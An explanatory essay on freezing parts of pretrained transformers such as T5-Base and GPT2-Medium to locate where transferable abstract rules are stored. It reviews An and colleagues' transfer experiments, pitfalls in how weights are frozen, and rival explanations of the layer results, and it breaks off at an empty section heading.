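# Freezing Parts of Pretrained Transformers to Find Where Transferable Abstract Skills Are Stored

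## Transformer parts, abstract skills and what freezing means

Language models such as T5 and GPT-2 are transformers, neural networks that read and write text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a transformer processes its input depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A trained model can sometimes apply a rule it learned on one set of symbols to another set that shares none of them. The rule might be stored in a small group of weights, or it might depend a little on nearly all of them. Researchers can investigate this by freezing part of the network, which means keeping its weights fixed while they train the rest on the new symbols. They then check whether the model learns the new task better than it otherwise would.

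*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy rule, x1x2 → X1X2, which replaces each of two symbols with its partner and keeps the order. A model trained on Latin letters, with examples such as ab → AB, can either memorise the string pairs or learn the rule, and its score on strings it has already seen will be the same either way. Greek letters distinguish the two cases because the memorised Latin strings don't help with γδ → ΓΔ. A model that has learned the rule still has to learn 24 letter pairings, such as γ with Γ, but it can then apply the rule to all 576 two-letter strings.

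The link between ab and AB is a surface pattern, a regularity that is specific to one task's symbols or format and is no longer useful when these change. The rule is an abstract concept, or abstract skill, because it holds across tasks with different symbols. An and colleagues mostly used the grammar of an artificial language, which is richer than the toy rule, and in a second set of tasks they used the meaning of logical operations. They trained a model on one task, then on another with the same rule and new symbols, and compared it with a model trained only on the second task.

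### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. In T5-Base, the version of T5 in which An and colleagues looked for their grammar, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, an early layer's output remains available to every later layer.

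A layer has two main sub-layers. The attention sub-layer moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, transforms each position separately. In T5-Base, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 768. T5 also rescales the input of each sub-layer, a step called layer normalisation.

Attention sub-layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output weights. Write $x_i$ for the rescaled vector at position $i$. A head computes

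$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

and adds $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. (Many models also divide $q_i \cdot k_j$ by a constant, and T5 adds to it a learned number that depends on the distance between the two positions.) The numbers $a_{ij}$ sum to one, so the head takes a weighted average over positions. Its query and key weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output weights determine what it carries over. In the toy task, a head that helps to keep the order might put most of its weight on the second input symbol while the model writes the second output symbol.

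Software usually stores the weights of all the heads in a sub-layer together. In T5-Base, the query weights of all twelve heads form one 768 × 768 matrix, in which each head has 64 rows. The key and value matrices are arranged the same way, and in the output matrix each head has 64 columns. Each head therefore has 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights, spread across four matrices that it shares with the other heads.

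T5 is an encoder-decoder model, with a stack of layers for each part. The encoder reads the input, and each position can attend to every other. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, and its self-attention covers only the tokens already written. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention sub-layer, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model with a single stack and no cross-attention, and it treats the input and output as one continuous text.

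Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), gave T5-Base 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, with 12 heads in every attention sub-layer. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) describes the same model as having one attention sub-layer in each encoder layer and two in each decoder layer. That makes 144 self-attention heads in the encoder, 144 self-attention heads in the decoder and 144 cross-attention heads, or 432 in all. The heads hold about 85 million weights, the 24 feed-forward layers hold about 113 million, and the table of token vectors accounts for nearly all of the rest of the model's roughly 220 million. An and colleagues use "middle layers" to mean the last layers of T5's encoder and the first of its decoder, where the two stacks meet.

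### Training and perplexity

Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. In the basic recipe of Raffel and colleagues, the model receives web text from which 15% of the tokens are missing and learns to fill the gaps. Fine-tuning continues the training of the same weights on a smaller set of examples from a particular task. (An and colleagues use "pre-training" for their first task as well, although the model has by then already been through the general stage.)

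Two kinds of score recur in this work. Exact-match accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct in every token. Perplexity is finer, since it depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct output. For an input $x$ and a correct output $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big)$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the correct tokens before the $j$-th. If a model gives the two tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Perplexity can rise after an intervention even when every answer stays correct, which makes it useful for measuring the small effect of a single head.

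### How freezing works

Let $\theta_i^{(t)}$ be the value of weight $i$ after $t$ training steps and $u_i^{(t)}$ the change that the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) would make next. Freezing a set $S$ of weights means training with the rule

$$\theta_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{(t)} & \text{if } i \in S \\ \theta_i^{(t)} + u_i^{(t)} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

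The frozen weights still take part in every computation, and the training signal still passes back through them to earlier layers. Freezing a head fixes how it responds to a given input. But as Aguilar (2026) emphasises in *What Should We Freeze?*, the inputs to frozen weights can change, because trainable weights elsewhere keep altering the residual stream.

Whole matrices are easy to freeze. The optimizer updates weights using gradients, which measure how the error would change with each weight. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the optimizer skips any matrix that has no gradient. PyTorch's "requires_grad" flag can switch off a matrix's gradients, but the optimizer doesn't check the flag, as a reply in the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* explains. A gradient left over from an earlier step can therefore still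 change a matrix that the researcher meant to freeze.

Freezing a single head is harder because the head is only a slice of each matrix, and the whole matrix needs a gradient so that the other heads can train. Masking can set the gradient to zero in the frozen head's rows and columns, but according to PyTorch's documentation, the optimizer still takes a step when the gradient is zero and skips it when the gradient is missing.

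With the optimizer AdamW, that step moves the weights. AdamW applies weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero that discourages large values. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, designed it so that the pull is separate from the gradient, which is exactly why masking the gradient fails to stop it. In the version that PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* documents, a weight whose gradient has been zero from the start changes by

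$$\theta^{(t+1)} = (1 - \gamma\lambda)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

with learning rate $\gamma$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$. An and colleagues fine-tuned on their grammar tasks with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.01, for up to 100,000 steps. At a constant rate, a masked weight would end at $(1 - 10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.990$ of its starting value, a loss of about 1%. At the rate of $10^{-4}$ that they used for their logic tasks, the loss would be nearly 10%. The version matters too. Loshchilov and Hutter did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so a coefficient of 0.01 in their original formula could take off 1% at every step.

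Zeroing gradients has failed to keep weights frozen in practice. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added tokens for Indian languages to an existing model and meant to train only the new tokens' rows in the vocabulary matrices. They zeroed the gradients of the old rows, but those rows still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English sentence-completion test with four options per question, fell from 71.5% before that run to 34.0%. They blame the drift for the collapse. It was probably not the only problem, since a later run on Indian-language text alone reached only 50.0%, and the score returned to its original 79.0% only when they mixed in some English. To fix the drift, they copied the old rows before each step and restored them immediately afterwards. Aguilar restores frozen weights in a similar way,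 then checks that they are bit-for-bit identical before and after training.

An and colleagues do not explain how they froze single heads. If they only masked gradients, the damage was probably slight. Shrinking all four slices by 1% makes the head's query-key products and its contribution to the residual stream each about 2% smaller, which seems too little to erase a grammar.

Even with exact restoration, the boundary of a head is a little arbitrary. In T5, each head in a layer has its own 32 learned numbers for distance, but all layers share them, so the third head of one layer uses the same 32 as the third head of the next. Anyone who freezes one head must either let these numbers train or freeze them for the matching heads in other layers too. In many newer models, several heads share one set of key and value weights, so Aguilar freezes such a group as a unit, including the query rows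 and output columns of every head in it.

Conversely, weights that nobody chose to freeze can stay fixed because of their number format. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps so few digits that adding a small update to a large weight can leave the weight unchanged. Aguilar estimates that in one model with 1.7 billion weights, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, typical updates to 35.2% of the feed-forward weights would be lost this way. In an experiment that compares frozen with trained weights in bf16, some of the "trained" weights may therefore not have changed.

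### Storing a rule, using it and being able to alter it

Researchers often conclude from these experiments that a skill is "in" certain heads. This can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence: the heads store the rule, the model uses them when it applies the rule, or changing them can alter the behaviour.

A component stores a rule if learning the rule changed its weights and those new values carry the rule into the next task. Freezing experiments can test this only with an assumption, which An and colleagues state. They reason that if part of the network holds the rule by itself, a new task can reuse that part without further training. Ordinary fine-tuning would partly overwrite it with details of the new task, so freezing it should prevent the forgetting and raise the score. The assumption is plausible, but a part might hold the rule and still need some adjustment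 to work with new symbols, in which case freezing it would lower the score. The score might also rise for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as less overfitting when fewer weights are trained.

Testing whether the trained model uses a component is easier, because one can remove the component and measure how far performance drops. But in the toy task, removing a head that only fetches the input symbols would hurt performance as much as removing one that keeps them in order, because the model needs both. A component can also hold the rule and still appear unnecessary if another component does the same work. An and colleagues mention that some of the heads they singled out are redundant.

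The power to alter behaviour is the weakest of the three guides to location. If a model has mastered the toy rule on Greek letters, swapping the output-matrix rows for Γ and Δ makes it answer γδ with ΔΓ, as though it had learned to reverse the order. The edit changes the behaviour without changing the weights that keep the order.

Something similar happens in real models. Earlier work had traced the ability to find a piece of information in a long text to a small set of attention heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) continued training their models on long texts with all query, key, value and output weights frozen, so only the other weights, such as the embeddings and feed-forward layers, could change. The average retrieval score still rose by 7.35 points on a 100-point scale in the models with the widest heads,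 but it did not change in those with the narrowest. Training the other weights can therefore improve retrieval, but this result doesn't show whether they store part of the skill or only give the frozen heads better inputs.

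## Transfer experiments that show an abstract skill was learned

Locating a rule in a model's weights requires evidence that the model learned it, and a high score on a task that follows the rule is weak evidence. As Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan explain in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022), inferring the rule from the score also requires assuming that the model would have failed without it. They fine-tuned T5-Base to copy and reverse strings of letters, using ten letters in training and ten others in the test. The model copied essentially all the new strings correctly and reversed 97% of them. It may have learned an abstract rule, but they could not exclude a simpler explanation. Different letters may have similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), so the model might respond to a new letter much as it does to an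 old one.

An and colleagues tried to come closer to establishing the missing premise by comparing a model that had the chance to learn the rule with one that didn't but was otherwise trained the same way.

### Three ways to train one model

Their design has three tasks. Task A teaches the rule, task B tests it in a new setting, and task C, the contrast task, resembles A but has a different rule. They train one copy of the model on B alone, another on A and then B, and another on C and then B. All three copies take the same test on B. The transfer gain from A is

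$$\Delta(A \Rightarrow B) = \mathrm{score}(A \Rightarrow B) - \mathrm{score}(B\ \text{alone})$$

and the gain from C has the same form.

Task B must follow the same rule as A without sharing its surface patterns. B's training examples must also leave out part of the rule, since otherwise the model could learn the whole rule from B alone. Task C must match A in symbols, number of examples and training steps, because extra training might help for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as practice at writing long outputs. If the model learns the rule from A, training on A should greatly improve performance on B, and training on C should help much less or hardly at all.

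### The grammar task

For task B, An and colleagues adapted the benchmark that Kim and Linzen introduced in *COGS* (2020). A model reads a simple English sentence and writes a formula that records who did what. The 24,155 training examples nest clauses at most two deep, while one test uses sentences nested three to twelve deep. A second test uses phrases such as "on the plate" to modify subjects, though they modify only objects in training. Small models that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training but only 16–35% across all the generalisation tests.

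Deep nesting has stayed difficult for models that write the formula directly. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) lists results from 2023 on a successor benchmark with the same training sentences. On clauses nested five to twelve deep, T5 scored 5.3% and LLaMA scored 12.1%. Wei's own system, which has fixed rules for combining phrases, scored 64.8%. The training sentences therefore contain useful information about deep nesting, but a model needs something extra to use it.

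Task A was meant to supply that. An and colleagues kept the grammar and replaced its words with others from a word list:

| Set | Input | Depth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Soke incurve huave the soon upon huave a ban bibb huave acetum goladar. | 3 | INCURVE(SOKE) LG UPON(SOON) LG BIBB(BAN) LG GOLADAR(ACETUM) |
| Task B, training | Emma liked that a girl saw. | 1 | LIKE(EMMA) CCOMP SEE(GIRL) |
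| Task B, test | Emma admired that Daniel liked that James meant that a lion froze. | 3 | ADMIRE(EMMA) CCOMP LIKE(DANIEL) CCOMP MEAN(JAMES) CCOMP FREEZE(LION) |
| Task C | The same sentence as for task A | 3 | (ACETUM)GOLADAR LG (BAN)BIBB LG (SOON)UPON LG (SOKE)INCURVE |

In the task A sentence, "soke" is a noun, "incurve" is a verb and "huave" functions as "that". The output lists each verb with its noun in brackets and joins the clauses with LG, whereas task B uses CCOMP. The full outputs also use NONE for roles that a clause leaves empty. Task C has the same inputs as A but reverses the order of the output.

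The example from A is deeper than anything in B's training set. A model trained on A before B has therefore seen the part of the grammar that B's training set lacks, though with different words. A and B do share "the", "a" and some punctuation, but task C has these too, so they can't by themselves explain why A helps more than C.

Tasks A and C have 34,175 examples each. An and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on the first task and up to 100,000 on B, with eight examples per step, and averaged six runs (three word lists with two random seeds each). The scores are exact-match accuracy in percent:

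| Model and test | B alone | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, deeper nesting | 23.1 | 88.2 | 15.4 |
| T5-Base, modified subjects | 14.3 | 55.6 | 16.5 |
| T5-Base, average | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT2-Medium, deeper nesting | 1.9 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT2-Medium, modified subjects | 14.1 | 47.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT2-Medium, average | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |

Both expectations hold. On average, training on A first adds about 53 points for T5-Base and 40 for GPT2-Medium, while training on C first adds essentially nothing. To set a ceiling for the nesting test, An and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same kind of sentences as in the test, which gave 95.7% for T5-Base and 93.2% for GPT2-Medium. Training on A first closes about nine tenths of the gap to that ceiling for T5-Base and about half for GPT2-Medium.

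The size of the effect varies a lot across runs and model sizes. The six T5-Base runs that produced the 88.2% figure ranged from 72.8% to 96.9%, so a gain of a few points from freezing would be hard to interpret without repeated runs. On the nesting test, task A raised T5-Small from 9.0% to 34.4% and T5-Large from 19.5% to 94.0%.

T5-Base also did better when task A was more varied, reaching 88.2% with the usual 32 words in the role of "huave" but 66.5% with only one. This fits the idea that variety discourages the model from tying the rule to particular words. T5-Base gained about 50 points as task A grew from roughly 300 examples to 3,400, but only about 5 more, and unsteadily, as it grew to 680,000.

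### Logical operations and natural language

In the logic version, the model evaluates expressions built from True, False and four operators. The symbols a1, b2, c3 and d4 stand for "and", "not both", "or" and "neither". The expressions in task A form chains, with each bracket inside another, and those in task B branch like trees. When An and colleagues tested "and", they left it out of B's training expressions, except for 100 short added expressions that covered all four operators. Task C uses the chains from A but gives the symbols other meanings, such as "implies".

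T5-Base scored 70.1% after B alone, 88.9% after A and then B, and 71.2% after C and then B. GPT2-Medium scored 64.7%, 76.3% and 64.0%, respectively. The examples were balanced between True and False, so guessing would give about 50%.

These results support a narrower claim than the grammar results do, because a1 means "and" in both tasks and only the shape of the expressions changes. The models learned a meaning for the symbol that did not depend on the chain format, but they did not have to apply that meaning to a new symbol.

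The natural-language version uses translation. Task A is German to French and task B is English to Romanian, so both source languages are Germanic and both target languages are Romance. Task C reverses the French word order. The English training sentences average 16 words and the test sentences 78. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, T5-Base scored 24.0 after training on B alone, 35.1 after A and then B, and 26.2 after C and then B. GPT2-Medium scored 16.4, 21.0 and 11.6 in the same three conditions.

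An and colleagues point out that C gives the same practice with long sentences as A, so length alone can't explain the gain from A. But real languages share names and many word stems, and nobody can specify exactly which rules German–French and English–Romanian translation have in common. The result is consistent with the transfer of a looser kind of grammar but doesn't isolate it.

### What pretraining adds

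An and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment with random starting weights. These models scored over 98% on held-out sentences from task A, but almost nothing carried over. T5-Base averaged 4.7% after training on B alone, 6.7% after A and then B, and 5.8% after C and then B. For GPT2-Medium, the averages were 5.1%, 6.8% and 4.7%. A model can therefore do very well on new sentences with familiar words and still have learned little that transfers.

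They conclude that general pretraining is critical for abstraction. Pretraining could matter in at least two ways. It might help the model extract the rule from A, or it might help the model apply to B's words a rule that it would have extracted anyway. A pretrained T5 already has an embedding that marks "Emma" as a name, whereas a randomly initialised model starts training on B with arbitrary embeddings for words that occur only in B.

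Other small models transfer structure without pretraining on general text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model to track a stack, a memory that releases the most recent item first. They then trained it on a puzzle that required following as many as four links between ten nodes, and it reached near-perfect accuracy faster than models that had started with other abstract tasks. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) used an 8-million-weight model and several artificial bracket languages. After training on one language, the model did relatively well on others when only its input and output embeddings could change.

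That work trained on 160 to 400 million tokens of the first language. Task A contains roughly 1.6 million words and symbols, which An and colleagues repeated about 23 times. Their random-start models may have failed partly because task A is small, so the result does not show that transferable rules always require general pretraining.

### The lag between learning the task and learning the rule

An and colleagues also measured when the transferable part appears in a pretrained T5-Base. They saved the model every 1,000 steps during training on A, fine-tuned each saved copy on B and tested it on deeper nesting. Accuracy on held-out sentences from A reached 90% of its eventual level about 48,000 steps before the transfer score did. They describe this as memorising first and abstracting later.

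"Memorising" is a bit strong, because the model could not have recalled the held-out sentences whole. Some of the lag may also come from the longer outputs in the test for B, which average about 77 words and symbols, compared with 30 in task A. If a model got each word or symbol right 99% of the time, independently, it would write 74% of the shorter outputs perfectly but only 46% of the longer ones. A steadily improving skill would therefore seem to appear later on B.

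Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a different order during the pretraining of GPT-2 small. They compared verbs of giving with verbs of motion, which take different kinds of noun after "to the". The model began to distinguish the two classes about 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, both distinctions began to appear at the same time. They did not test transfer to unseen words, so these results don't contradict the 48,000-step lag, but they count against treating "memorise, then abstract" as a general law of how transformers learn.

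A high score on task A is a poor sign that the model has learned the rule well enough for an experiment to locate it. An and colleagues fine-tuned from the final checkpoint of task A, well after the in-task score had levelled off.

### A missing rule or a conflicting one

Task C is meant to measure how much generic practice helps without the right rule. But C also trains the model to write everything in the opposite order, which could interfere with B. If generic practice raised the score by 20 points and interference lowered it by 20, C would seem to have no effect.

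Two results suggest such interference. On the nesting test, T5-Base scored 15.4% after C and then B, compared with 23.1% after B alone. In the translation experiment, GPT2-Medium scored 4.8 BLEU points lower in the same comparison.

Studies of other models suggest that reversal makes transfer especially hard. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) reports that BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, fails to become multilingual if one of its languages has inverted word order. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) reports that transfer between languages with different word orders suffers significantly when they share no word pieces. This may also affect transfer between tasks A and B, which share very few words.

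Shuffling word order seems to do much less damage. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes training a translation model on one language pair with shuffled word order, then on another pair with normal order. Shuffling the source sentences had about the same effect as shuffling the target sentences. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), which covers the same experiment, reports that the shuffled first stage still improved results by more than 2 BLEU points over training on the second pair alone.

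Shinnick and colleagues saw a similar split between two altered versions of their stack task. Suppose the model stores A, then B, removes one item and stores C. A stack removes the newest item and ends up holding A and C, while a queue removes the oldest and ends up holding B and C. Training first on the queue gave worse results than no abstract training. When they kept the stack but shuffled its final contents, much of the benefit remained. A control with a coherent but different rule can therefore make the original rule look more important than a control that only scrambles it does.

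The 65-point gain from A on the nesting test is measured against B alone, so it doesn't depend on C. But interference weakens the argument that generic practice contributes almost nothing to that gain. A version of task A with randomly shuffled clauses would be a useful additional control. Without it, the best evidence comes from smaller changes to the grammar, which preserve the overall clause order.

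### A grammar or an output format

An and colleagues changed the grammar of task A on one side at a time, then trained T5-Base on the unchanged task B. The scores are for deeper nesting, where B alone gives 23.1%:

| Change to task A | Change on the input side | Change on the output side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Detail added to the input or removed from the output | 86.0 | 41.6 |
| Order reversed within each clause | 76.2 | 33.5 |
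| Nested structure in place of a chain | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Whole order reversed | 15.0 | 15.4 |

The added details are adjectives that have no counterpart in the output. The removed details are the nouns, leaving only verbs with empty brackets.

The results with changed outputs suggest that generic practice doesn't explain most of the gain. The version with nested outputs still gives the model deep sentences and long formulas, and it doesn't reverse everything, yet it adds only 6 points over B alone. The other two partial changes add 10 and 18 points. These versions could interfere with B too, but it seems unlikely that interference hides most of a 65-point generic benefit in all of them. Changed outputs also don't necessarily interfere with B. When An and colleagues mixed reversed outputs into the version without nouns, with a prefix that told the model which format to use, the score rose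 slightly, from 41.6% to 43.0%.

The table also shows that changes to the output reduce performance far more than most changes to the input, which is odd if the model has learned a grammar of sentences. Perhaps it has mainly learned to write formulas of a certain form.

Output notation affects scores on this benchmark. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list a score of 0% for T5 on deeper clauses in the original COGS notation, which numbers each person and event by its position in the sentence. An and colleagues replaced the numbers with the words themselves, and T5-Base reached 23.1% from B alone, although the training set-ups also differed.

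The length of training examples also affects scores on deeply nested sentences, which rose sharply when Wu and colleagues joined short examples into longer ones without adding any deeper nesting. They attribute most of the original failure to the lack of long training sequences. Models may therefore need to learn less new grammar to pass the nesting test than it seems.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model builds nested phrases internally. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, wrote a program from operations that a transformer can carry out. The program matches flat patterns without recursive grammar rules, yet scores 100% on deeper clauses in a variant of COGS. A flat solution is therefore possible, but this result doesn't show whether T5 learned one.

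Still, output format can't be the whole explanation. When An and colleagues reversed the input of task A, the output kept exactly the structure that task B requires, but T5-Base scored only 15.0%. Knowing how to write the formulas didn't help the model after it had learned to read sentences backwards. Reversing either the input or the output makes the first clause of the input the last clause of the output. The model probably transfers a procedure for going through the clauses in order and writing each in a particular form. If so, reversing both the input and the output of task A should restore part of the transfer.

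This is close to what An and colleagues claim. They define the abstract concept in the grammar task as the mapping from the input grammar to the output grammar, so the form of the output is part of the rule. They can also point to the logic task, where the output format is the same in A, B and C (True or False), yet only A helps. They argue that earlier studies that found no abstraction in neural networks used tests that also required other abilities, such as reasoning, and that some used models without pretraining.

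An and colleagues make a strong case that something specific to A's rule transfers. It is more doubtful that "grammar" is the right word for it, at least if the word suggests knowledge that the model could use for other purposes. They ran their layer and head experiments mainly with T5-Base on the nesting test, so any components they found this way might only keep clauses in order or write the formulas, without holding a general grammar of the input sentences.

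## Freezing one layer or sub-layer at a time

T5-Base retains something it learned from task A after it is fine-tuned on task B. To find which weights store it, An and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on B with one part of the model frozen at a time and looked for parts that raised the score when frozen. They first froze whole layers, then separately froze the attention and feed-forward parts of the most promising ones.

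### From a higher score to a stored rule

An and colleagues' reason for expecting a gain from freezing has two premises, and their conclusion also depends on a third:

1. Fine-tuning on B partly overwrites the rule.
2. A part that stores the rule by itself can work in B unchanged.
3. Freezing that part has no other effect that would raise the score.

The third premise allows a researcher to reason backwards, from a higher score to a store.

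An and colleagues treat the first premise as a general property of fine-tuning and don't test it separately. The nesting experiment can't have much forgetting to prevent, since training on A first already brings T5-Base within 7.5 points of its ceiling. They also tried to guard against forgetting by saving the model every 10,000 steps and testing the first copy that reached the best score on held-out examples. This may be poor protection, because if the held-out examples are as shallow as B's training examples, a model can score perfectly on them after it has begun to lose the ability to handle deeper nesting. Testing every saved copy on deeply nested sentences would help, because forgetting should make the scores peak and then decline.

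The second premise can fail even if the rule is stored in one place. For example, one head might keep the symbols of the toy task in order, and recognise them by a feature that the vectors of Latin letters share. Greek letters may lack this feature. Training could then change either the Greek letters' vectors or the head, but if the head is frozen, only the vectors can change. If changing the vectors works less well, the score falls and the experiment fails to identify the head as the place where the rule is stored.

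Freezing can also help when there is no earlier task to forget, which is a problem for the third premise. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have the same architecture. The 24-layer versions got better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative when the first 12 to 16 layers stayed frozen. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had more trainable weights than the task needed. Freezing may also have protected something learned in general pretraining, but it can't have protected a rule learned in task A, because there was no task A.

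A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because a layer can store the rule without benefiting from being frozen. Another layer may hold a copy of the rule that survives fine-tuning, or the learning rate may be so low that the frozen layer would hardly have changed anyway.

### The two layers that helped T5-Base

An and colleagues froze each of T5-Base's 24 layers in turn while fine-tuning on task B. The score improved when they froze the last encoder layer or the first decoder layer. It did not improve when they froze the same two layers in a model first trained on contrast task C. They also froze the attention and feed-forward parts of the two layers separately, and freezing attention helped more.

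An and colleagues ran the layer experiments on only one of their three word lists. On that list, ordinary fine-tuning after task A gave 92.8%, so freezing a layer could add at most 7.2 points. The six runs behind T5-Base's 88.2% average on the nesting test had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Some of that spread comes from differences between word lists, so the noise within one list may be smaller, but they report no spread for the layer experiments.

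Noise matters more when there are 24 layers to choose from, because even if their scores differed only by chance, the highest would typically lie about two standard deviations above the average. But the two highest scores belong to neighbouring layers, which would happen by chance only one time in twelve, so there is some evidence that the gains are real. Repeating the sweep on the other two word lists would be much better evidence. They may not have done this because of the compute required. By their figures, one fine-tuning run and its test take about 17 GPU-hours, so a single sweep takes roughly 400.

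The check with task C rules out the explanation that freezing these layers helps any model on B. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that freezing reduces overfitting. After C, the model scored only 13.9% on this word list, presumably because it lacked the right rule, which reducing overfitting would not supply. Freezing could still reduce overfitting in a model that already knows the rule.

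The other 22 layers are a better control for the number of weights trained. Every encoder layer has about 7.1 million weights in its attention and feed-forward parts, and every decoder layer has about 9.4 million. If the benefit came simply from training fewer weights, freezing any layer in the same stack should have helped about equally. The comparison within the two layers is also evidence against that explanation. Together, their attention parts contain about 7.1 million weights and their feed-forward parts about 9.4 million, but freezing the attention parts helped more.

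So these two layers are special, at least on one word list, and their attention weights probably matter more than their feed-forward weights. An and colleagues infer that the layers store part of the rule, but the layers' unusual position in the model could also explain the results.

### Mid-depth or the meeting point of two stacks

The last encoder layer and the first decoder layer are "middle layers" in the sense that they are layers 12 and 13 of 24. However, the first decoder layer is also the first to process the tokens that the model generates, and the last encoder layer produces the vectors that cross-attention uses in all 12 decoder layers. The two layers might matter because abstract rules are stored at mid-depth, or because this is where the encoder passes its results to the decoder.

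If the second explanation is right, the frozen layers need not contain the rule. Freezing them would help to keep the encoder's output in the same form, so that later layers that learned a procedure on task A still receive inputs they can use. The rule might be in those later layers.

Work on translation makes this plausible. Gheini, Ren and May (2021), in *Cross-Attention is All You Need*, started with a French–English model that had six encoder and six decoder layers, then replaced one of its languages. They gave the new language random embeddings and trained these along with different parts of the model. The table gives BLEU scores, with the source language first:

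| Trained besides the new embeddings | Romanian–English | Japanese–English | German–English | Hausa–English | French–Spanish | French–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All encoder and decoder layers | 31.0 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 8.8 | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| Cross-attention only | 30.9 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 8.4 | 26.5 | 19.6 |
| Cross-attention only, from random values | 27.9 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| Nothing else | 29.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |

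Training cross-attention alone came within 2 points of training every layer. Starting from its pretrained weights gave better scores than starting from random values for all six language pairs, but keeping those weights fixed lowered the score for five of the six, by as much as 8 points for French–German. A component's pretrained weights can therefore be useful and still need to change, which contradicts the second premise of the freezing argument.

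In the last row, all the other layers are frozen too, whereas An and colleagues froze one layer of T5-Base and the remaining 23 could adapt to it. Freezing only cross-attention and training everything else would be closer to their experiment, and the loss might be smaller.

The losses were largest when the target language changed. Gheini and colleagues say this is because a new target language affects the key and value matrices, while a new source language affects only the query matrix. This seems backwards, because keys and values come from the encoder, which reads the source. A simpler explanation might be that a decoder trained to write English needs more adjustment to write German than to receive German input.

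They also measured forgetting directly. The original model scored 35.0 on French–English. After training every layer for French–Spanish, they put the original embeddings back and tested French–English again, and the score fell to 0.2. The model in which they trained only cross-attention retained much more. This supports the first premise, but "forgetting" is ambiguous here. The fully trained model could still translate. It had lost the ability to work with its old embeddings and write English, but it may have kept whatever general procedure the two tasks share.

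Freezing may preserve such a procedure by forcing new words to take on vectors that the network can already process. Gheini and colleagues took each German word part that appeared in a dictionary and found the French one with the most similar vector. The pair was a correct translation 55% of the time in the model that trained only cross-attention, compared with 19.7% after training every layer. Freezing two layers of T5-Base might constrain the words of task B in the same way, but more weakly.

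Separating the effect of depth from that of the encoder-decoder handover would require a different model or a finer intervention. Researchers could use a model with 12 encoder layers and four decoder layers, where the handover isn't at the halfway point. They could also freeze only the cross-attention in T5's first decoder layer and not the self-attention, since An and colleagues grouped the two together.

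GPT2-Medium would be an obvious comparison because it has 24 layers in a single stack, but An and colleagues did not localise the rule in it. A gain around layers 12 and 13 would favour the depth explanation. The experiment would need many repeats because GPT2-Medium's six scores after A and then B ranged from 23.9% to 63.8%.

Even that result might not settle the question. *LLaMAX2* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that decoder-only models have an internal encoder and decoder, with the lower layers mainly processing the input and the upper ones mainly producing the output. If so, GPT-2 also switches from one to the other somewhere in its layers. *LLaMAX2* trained each layer of its model separately and found that training intermediate layers, especially layer 20, harmed translation. This could be because these layers hold something that further training disrupts, or because later layers depend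 on the intermediate layers' output staying in a familiar form.

### Which layers need training

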